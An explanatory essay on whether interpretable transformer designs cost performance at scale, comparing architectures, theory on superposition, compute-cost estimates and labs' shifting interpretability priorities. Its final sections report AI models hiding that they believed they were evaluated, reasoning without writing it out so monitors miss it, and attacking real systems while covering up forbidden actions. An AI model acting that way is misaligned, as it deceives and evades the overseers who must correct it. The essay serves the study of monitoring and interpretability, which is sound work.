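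Readability also depends on how a developer divides a fixed training budget between model size and the amount of text. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no single split is best for all their readability measures, and training on more text even made the circuits of weight-sparse models larger. A trend in readability can therefore come from how the models were trained as much as from their size.

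A fair test compares readability at equal loss, as Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did with very small models. They trained 35 models with five layers and a 256-dimensional stream on simple children's stories. The models differ in the width of the MLP and in how many of its neurons may be active on each token. The width M is the number of neurons divided by 256, and K is the number of active neurons. They fitted this formula to the results:

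loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

Cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, but making the MLP about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that highly sparse, readable models may therefore not have to sacrifice performance.

The factor of 2.3, however, compares two sparse models. Their main model has 8,192 MLP neurons per layer, with 8 active, and matches the loss of a dense model one-eighth as wide, with 1,024. Excluding embeddings, the sparse model has about 22 million parameters and the dense model has about 4 million, a size multiplier of 0.18. The sparse model must also score all 8,192 neurons to find the top 8, so its MLP needs at least four times as many multiplications.

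The sparse model was much more readable than the dense model with equal loss. A language model read a description of a neuron and judged which of 20 passages would activate it. Its judgments were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the dense one, compared with 50% for guessing. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one (8,192) reached only 67%, so the extra width alone doesn't explain the gain. But all 35 models have the same depth and stream size, and only one of the sparse ones was scored for readability. The formula also has no loss floor, so it can't be used to predict what would happen in a much larger model.

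### The trend in each design

The confidence column refers to the trends, not to the individual measurements.

| Design | Largest size tested | Held equal | Trend in cost | Trend in readability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU alone | not stated | size | multiplier worsens | not reported | low |
| SoLU with LayerNorm | 50B | size, text, settings | flat, close to zero | gain shrinks at 50B | high for cost, low for readability |
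| Bilinear layers | 500M | roughly size and text | small gap, may narrow | not measured | low |
| Backpack | 350M with a matched baseline | size and text | no clear trend | not measured | low |
| CRATE | 81M | number of layers | unclear | lead shrinks from 3 to 12 layers | low |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3B | loss | depends on the unit | not compared across sizes | low |
| Monet | 4.1B | roughly total size, text | slightly worse at all three sizes | not measured | moderate for cost |
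| MoE-X | 555M active | expert layout | from slightly worse to slightly better | may improve, unequal comparison | low |
| Wide experts | 274M | computation per token | unclear | one full comparison | very low |
| Sparse Transformer | about 22M outside embeddings | loss | only MLP width varied | one sparse model scored | none |
| Weight-sparse models | tens of millions of nonzero weights | loss | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, not split by size | hard to maintain | low |
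| Sparse attention | 7B | same model before and after | allowed loss set by researchers | smaller circuits at both sizes | low |
| GPT-2 without LayerNorm | 1.5B | size, extra training | gap of 0.07 nats at 124M, 0.03 at 1.5B | not measured | low |
| Bridges | 4 layers | dense model unchanged | one size only | two channels tested | none |
| Concept layers | 10²⁰ operations with a baseline, 8B without | text, roughly compute | gap narrows, partly from shrinking overhead | own measures improve | low |

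SoLU with LayerNorm is the only design whose performance loss and readability researchers measured against closely matched standard models at more than two sizes. Its performance loss stays flat as models grow, but it is also the design most likely to have hidden superposition, so we can learn little from this about how much performance models would lose without superposition. Most other rows are based on one or two pairs of models. A few designs seem to catch up with standard models as they grow, but a fixed overhead, a weak baseline or better tuning of the large models could explain each case.

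The evidence is stronger for mixtures of experts in general. Mack and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the computational advantage of mixtures of experts over dense models keeps growing with scale. This should help interpretable models built from experts keep up with dense models, but ordinary mixtures of experts get the same advantage.

### The case for an unavoidable cost

Because the measurements are limited, the answer depends more on theory. An informal argument extends the superposition argument to larger models. Adding neurons doesn't end the shortage of neurons, because there are always finer distinctions that would lower the loss a little more, and a larger standard model would use superposition to represent those too. This suggests that the performance penalty persists at every model size, but not how large it is. The argument also assumes that training finds the best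 use of each neuron.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, make part of this precise. They ask how many neurons a network needs to compute with overlapping features, which is harder than merely storing them. Their main task takes a list of yes-or-no features and works out, for every pair, whether both are on. The readable solution gives each pair its own neuron:

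ReLU(a + b − 1)

This is 1 if a and b are both on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features it takes 499,500 neurons. The alternative connects each neuron to a random selection of features, again with 1 subtracted:

1. A neuron that reads a, b, c and d is active whenever at least two of them are on, so on its own it can't tell which two.
2. Many other neurons also read both a and b, but each combines them with a different selection of features.
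3. Averaging all the neurons that read both a and b gives a value near 1 if both are on. Otherwise only a few are active by chance, and the average is near 0.

This works if few features are on at once. Hänni and colleagues extend it to deep networks by adding layers that clean up the accumulated errors. They prove that a network with d neurons per layer can imitate a logical circuit with roughly d^1.5 features per layer. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of how many features are on, 10,000 neurons could replace 1 million neurons that each represent one feature, and 1 million could replace 1 billion. On this account, a readable network would need 100 times as many neurons in the first case and 1,000 times as many in the second.

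Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that a network with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features for the tasks they study. Their proof counts the possible tasks. For example, there are 1,000! ways to reorder 1,000 features, and a network that can be set up to perform any of them needs different weights for each. Distinguishing these settings takes at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. The same reasoning applies to combining pairs of features, and it still holds if the network makes some errors. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the n²/log n limit.

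### What the proofs don't show

The same counting argument weakens the case that a readable layer must use more parameters. Adler and Shavit point out that their bound on the information in the weights holds with or without superposition, so a network with superposition needs that information too. Suppose a layer has to combine 1 million specific pairs drawn from 1 million features. The table compares the readable layer with Adler and Shavit's construction, ignoring constant factors in their construction.

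| | Neurons | Weights in an ordinary grid | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per pair | 1 million | 1 trillion | 2 million |
| Superposition | 20,000 | 400 million | up to 400 million |

The readable layer has 50 times as many neurons and, if stored as a dense matrix, 2,500 times as many weights. But each neuron has only two connections, and recording where all the connections go takes about 40 million bits. By the counting argument, any network needs at least about 39 million bits, so the readable layer is nearly as compact as possible in terms of information.

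The overhead here comes from storing and multiplying zeros. If hardware could skip them with no overhead, the readable layer would need less computation than the overlapping one. Current chips can't, and Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised ones would remain less efficient on scattered weights. For tasks like this one, the theory gives a strong reason to expect that a readable layer needs more neurons, while any extra computation depends on the hardware.

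It is unclear how much of this carries over to trained language models. Both papers assume features that are either on or off, with very few on at once. The size of Adler and Shavit's network grows exponentially with the number of active features, while the size of Hänni and colleagues' grows with the square of that number. With 48 active features, as in the ParityTransformer's MLP inputs, Hänni and colleagues' formula would guarantee a saving in size only above roughly 12 billion features per layer. These guarantees apply to particular constructions, and a trained network may do better by tolerating errors. Hänni and colleagues add that real features may take many values or be active much of the time, and that their whole approach "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

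Both papers show how efficiently a network can compute certain features, but neither addresses loss or how many of those features a language model needs to predict text well.

Some evidence suggests that training finds solutions of this kind. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in toy networks after ordinary training. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the task of combining pairs in another toy model, but gives the network each input separately, which avoids the difficulty of starting from overlapping features. Korznikov and colleagues went beyond toy tasks, using a small model of children's stories. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers with 8,192, and it reproduced the output with a relative squared error of 8%. A typical dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, including unrelated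 ones for body parts and expressions of time. In this model, a trained layer of readable neurons could therefore be compressed about eightfold into mixed ones.

### The case that some readability is free

Elhage and colleagues suggest that many models may perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. A huge number of weight settings give nearly the same loss, and ordinary training doesn't favor the most readable of them. If a model's features are at right angles to each other and merely rotated away from the neurons, lining them up with the neurons doesn't reduce performance.

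Several results fit this view. Bilinear layers allow exact analysis of part of the computation with almost no loss in performance, and sparse attention removes more than 99% of a model's connections with a small loss. Neurons in ordinary mixture-of-experts models also seem easier to interpret than those in dense models, although nobody designed these models to be interpretable.

However, none of these models is fully interpretable, so both arguments could be right. A designer could first remove complexity that doesn't help lower the loss, and performance would start to drop only when they reached the superposition that the model relies on. The capability-interpretability frontier would then be nearly flat close to a standard model and become steep towards a fully interpretable one. Designs that appear to lose no performance would lie on the flat part, and weight-sparse models on the steep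 part.

The effect of scale depends on whether the flat part of the trade-off curve, where interpretability improves without hurting performance, gets longer or shorter as models grow. More neurons could leave more room to rearrange a model's computation without making it perform worse. But Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, no design could make those parts of the model readable, however much performance was sacrificed.

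### An experiment that could decide it

Nobody has yet trained matched readable and standard models at several budgets while holding readability fixed. One version of the experiment would go as follows:

1. Choose four training budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations, counting multiplications by zero. At 20 tokens per parameter, the standard models would have about 90 million to 2.9 billion parameters.
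2. At each budget, train the standard design at five sizes and the readable design at five sizes and three levels of strictness, such as different shares of zero weights. Use the same text and tokens for all of them, put equal effort into tuning both designs, and let every learning-rate schedule finish.
3. Score all the models with a readability measure that works on both designs, and set the target score in advance. Interpolate between the levels of strictness to estimate the lowest loss at which the readable design meets the target.
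4. Fit the constant gap, the constant multiplier and the changed exponent to the three smaller budgets, and see which best predicts the result at the largest.

These 80 runs would use about 2.2 × 10²² operations, less than a third of what Steerling-8B used. The patterns should be far enough apart to distinguish. Suppose the gap is 0.05 nats at 2.9 billion parameters. At 90 million, it would be 0.05 nats if the gap is constant, about 0.10 if the exponent is 0.32 instead of 0.34, and about 0.16 if the multiplier is constant. Repeating the best runs with different random starts would show whether noise is large enough to hide these differences. Fixed overheads such as a concept list would have to be scaled with the model, or they would distort the smallest models' results.

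Holding readability fixed is the main difficulty. Circuit size can be measured in both designs, but the circuits would have to pass a check on the unpruned model. Another option is the share of weights with a robust rule, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured, but weights with tiny effects are hard to score, and larger models may have more of them. The choice of tasks also matters, because a large model might close quotation marks with a small, readable circuit and do everything else in a way nobody can follow. The test would need some tasks that stay the same at every budget and others near the limit of each model's ability.

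Even then, the largest model in the experiment might be too small. SoLU's gain in readable neurons weakened only at 50 billion parameters, well above that model's size.

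## What the cost means for frontier systems

Until someone runs that experiment, any estimate of how much more computation an interpretable frontier model would need has to start from compute multipliers measured on small models. A developer could buy the extra computation, or keep to its rivals' budget and release models that perform as well as its rivals' models did months or years earlier.

### From a multiplier to money and delay

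Suppose that training a frontier model costs $1 billion and that an H100 costs $2 an hour. The budget would pay for about 76,000 chips running for nine months. A readable model of the same ability would cost $1.4 billion with a compute multiplier of 1.4, or $100 billion with a multiplier of 100.

The delay depends on how quickly the computation behind frontier models grows:

delay = log₂(multiplier) × doubling time

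Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. A multiplier of 100 is 6.6 doublings, or about 35 months of growth. The table applies both calculations to some of the designs.

| Design | Compute multiplier | Cost in place of $1 billion | Delay, doubling every 5.2 months | Delay, doubling every 9 months |
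|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept module, extra computation only | 1.03 | $1.03 billion | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Backpack, 170M | 1.4 | $1.4 billion | 2.5 months | 4.4 months |
| ParityTransformer, 1.3B | 8 | $8 billion | 16 months | 27 months |
| Weight-sparse, low estimate | 100 | $100 billion | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| Weight-sparse, high estimate | 1,000 | $1 trillion | 4.3 years | 7.5 years |

The last column allows for slower growth. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and the computing power used in training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever. Part of the past growth also came from longer training. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs will reach about nine months by around 2027, and that training for longer makes little economic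 sense. Growth would then slow unless developers added chips faster.

Better algorithms shorten the delay. Effective compute is a measure that treats algorithmic improvements as extra computation. Assuming algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year, and a weight-sparse model would be 1.7 to 2.6 years behind.

That works only if the readable design benefits from the same improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help small models only a little and large ones much more. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ training operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A readable design that needed 1.4 times the computation of a dense model and couldn't use experts would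 then need 1.5 times the computation of the mixture of experts at the smaller scale and 5.6 times at the larger, so its delay would grow from about three months to more than a year.

The delay also persists. When the readable model reaches today's frontier, standard models will be ahead by the same number of months, or by more if the multiplier rises with scale.

For the largest multipliers, hardware is also an obstacle. The $100 billion run would need 7.6 million H100s for nine months, and the largest known AI data center has the capacity of 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Generating each reply with a weight-sparse model also costs more by the same factor. With current software, a reply that now costs one cent would cost between $1 and $10.

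### The competitiveness argument

These figures matter because of an argument about what developers will put up with:

1. Developers won't accept a large loss of performance in exchange for readability.
2. They might accept a small loss, or a government might require them to.
3. Even a small loss is worth accepting only if the model is still readable at frontier size.

If all three are right, an interpretable frontier model needs an architecture that stays interpretable and performs nearly as well as a standard one at a scale where nobody has tested such a design.

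Elhage and colleagues thought in 2022 that companies would be unwilling to adopt a much less efficient architecture, even for a dramatic gain in readability. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has really tested it, because no design has offered a dramatic gain at frontier size. If an interpretable model needed 100 or more times the compute of a standard frontier model, willingness would hardly matter, because no single site has enough chips to train it.

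The argument also holds only if one developer uses an interpretable architecture and its rivals don't. If all of them had to use the same design, none would fall behind the others, but their customers would still get weaker or more expensive models.

A small increase in compute looks affordable. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, needing 1.4 times as much compute is equivalent to three months of budget growth. But a small performance penalty doesn't guarantee adoption. SoLU with the extra LayerNorm lost almost no performance and still didn't catch on, perhaps because the gain in readability was doubtful.

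A legal requirement that models be readable would be hard to apply because there is no agreed test for readability. If the rule relied on a score that can improve without the model becoming easier to understand, it could make every developer sacrifice performance for very little gain in understanding.

The claim about frontier size has the least evidence. SoLU's gain in readable neurons shrank at 50 billion parameters, and Elhage and colleagues took this as a reason to test interpretability ideas on the largest models rather than rely on results from small ones. Few researchers have been able to do this. Steerling-8B is large by the standards of this field, but the largest known data center, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform as many operations as its training required in about two minutes.

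Gao and colleagues expect that even if their method scaled well, complex behaviour in more capable models would produce extremely large and complicated circuits. People might then need AI systems to read them. They suspect that a lack of good basic units for describing a model's computation is holding back this kind of automated work, and they think sparse circuits could supply those units. If so, a frontier model might only need to be simple enough for another model to read reliably, which is an easier standard to meet than being readable by a person. Someone would still have to check the model doing the reading.

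### What OpenAI, Guide Labs and Anthropic have concluded

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI write that their weight-sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also write that it will be infeasible either to train an interpretable frontier model this way or to explain an existing one completely. They propose two uses that would take less compute.

One option is to build a series of interpretable models for study, up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's main model of 2020. Sparse and dense models of all sizes may share recurring circuit patterns, though there is little evidence for this so far. If they do, researchers could learn from the study models what to look for in frontier models. Pairing the study models with dense ones through bridges would also let researchers directly compare how each handles superposition.

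Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A weight-sparse model of the same ability would need 100 to 1,000 times as many, or 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶. On H100s running at 40% of peak speed and costing $2 an hour, training it would cost about $44 million to $440 million. A large developer could afford that. Keeping the model readable would be harder, since it would presumably need far more nonzero weights than the tens of millions at which Gao and colleagues had trouble doing this.

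The other proposal is to give a frontier model a sparse partner that covers only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. This wouldn't explain the whole frontier model, but Gao and colleagues think it could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

Guide Labs is much more optimistic. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, argues in the essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised March 2026) that the company has disproved the assumption that large interpretable models must sacrifice performance. His evidence is Steerling-8B, which performs within range of other models with about 8 billion parameters that were trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data. Adebayo sees no conflict between capability and understanding, but he doesn't claim that an interpretable model has matched the frontier, which would be a much stronger result.

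Adebayo also points to the benefits of interpretable architectures. Suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful output reduced the rate of such output from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. A company might well accept a few percent more computation for a control that it can adjust without retraining. But 29% is still far too high for the control to be the only safeguard.

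OpenAI's pessimism and Guide Labs' optimism are less contradictory than they sound, because the two groups are estimating the performance lost to different kinds of interpretability. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI want to trace a behaviour through individual connections. Guide Labs labels the contents of one vector near the end of the model and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. A developer could accept both estimates and conclude that labelling that vector sacrifices little performance, while making the computation readable sacrifices much more.

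Anthropic held in 2022 that a readable design has to be competitive, but Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that a design with minor losses and major gains in interpretability "may still be worth pursuing".

### What post-hoc tools lose

Post-hoc tools don't change the deployed model, so any loss is in how accurately they explain it. Researchers can measure that loss by replacing a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them and seeing how much worse its predictions become.

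Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer of a model's residual stream usually reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several autoencoders, which could reduce performance further.

Bushnaq thinks many people missed this because of how papers report the loss. A common measure compares the damage from the autoencoder with the damage from deleting the activations altogether. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.1 nats, which rises to 2.3 with the autoencoder and to 12.1 with the activations deleted:

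(12.1 − 2.3) / (12.1 − 2.1) = 0.98

By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a standard model needs 20 times as much training compute to lower its loss from 2.3 to 2.1. The 2% of performance that the autoencoder seems to lose therefore corresponds to 95% of the training compute. In the replies, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the general point but cautioned that the right scaling curve for such a conversion is usually hard to find.

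These multipliers of 10 to 100 or more are close to the ones for weight-sparse models, but a weight-sparse model's multiplier is the extra compute its users need, whereas an autoencoder's shows how much of the model's ability the explanation leaves out. That gap may not matter to someone who wants to know roughly what a model is representing, but it is serious for someone who wants to rule out a hidden feature. Bushnaq's estimate is from 2024, and newer autoencoders may do better.

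Working directly with neurons might avoid much of this loss. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, summarises a finding by the interpretability company Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised the loss by only 2.9%. Making up for that would take about 1.6 times as much training compute, based on the exponent that Madsen and colleagues fitted to ordinary next-token models. The comparison with autoencoders favours neurons, though, because the remaining 8% of activations keep their exact values and still have to be interpreted.

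*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Nick Cammarata for Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in standard models with up to trillions of parameters. In Cammarata's view, the field misread its early examples of superposition. Many of those examples came from the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. After ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. The improvements were meant to help deep layers learn, but in this case they also made the network easier to interpret.

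If the same holds for language models, a useful amount of readability could require almost no loss of capability, and designs that sacrifice a lot of capability for it would be mostly unnecessary. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. The InceptionV1 result comes from an image model, and even when a network's neurons have clear meanings, the way they combine can be hard to follow.

Another approach translates activations into ordinary text instead of listing features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to explain. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

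In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it. The method's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

The tool also takes computation to run, because each description is generated by a model that began as a copy of the one under study. Generating a 100-token description takes roughly as much computation as generating 100 tokens of ordinary output, so explaining every token would multiply the total computation by about 100, as in the more efficient weight-sparse models. An auditor can avoid most of that by explaining only a few suspicious tokens, whereas an interpretable architecture needs extra computation on every token.

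Adebayo objects that a convincing explanation from any such tool may have little to do with the model. In one test, fifteen methods for showing which parts of an image a network relies on still gave plausible results after the network's last layer was replaced with random numbers. Those methods are older and simpler than the current tools for language models, but the same check is useful for the current tools too, because an explanation that looks just as good after the model is broken isn't evidence about how the model works.

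### The turn towards existing models

The leading laboratories have been moving towards tools they can use now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, earlier described the goal of interpretability as something like a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving more immediate safety problems and measuring progress on them.

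Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic runs monitors based on it in production, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

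Interpretability is urgent largely because of how recent models behave. People can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what caused this.

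A readable architecture doesn't meet these needs well because it can only help with models that haven't been trained yet, so it can't explain a recent incident. Over a longer period, the same trend strengthens the case for giving up some performance for readability, since the less a model writes down, the more its overseers depend on what they can read inside it. It is uncertain whether either route can give them enough information. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural testing would miss.

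It is also hard to tell whether any frontier developer has released a model with an architecture chosen for readability because, as testingthewaters notes, the architectures of the leading laboratories' models aren't public. The work that Lindsey describes inspects the activations of existing Claude models, and OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are research models that their designers don't expect to reach the frontier. Neither is evidence that a laboratory has accepted a capability penalty in a product. A developer could have adopted a design with no measurable penalty, such as SoLU, without anyone outside noticing.
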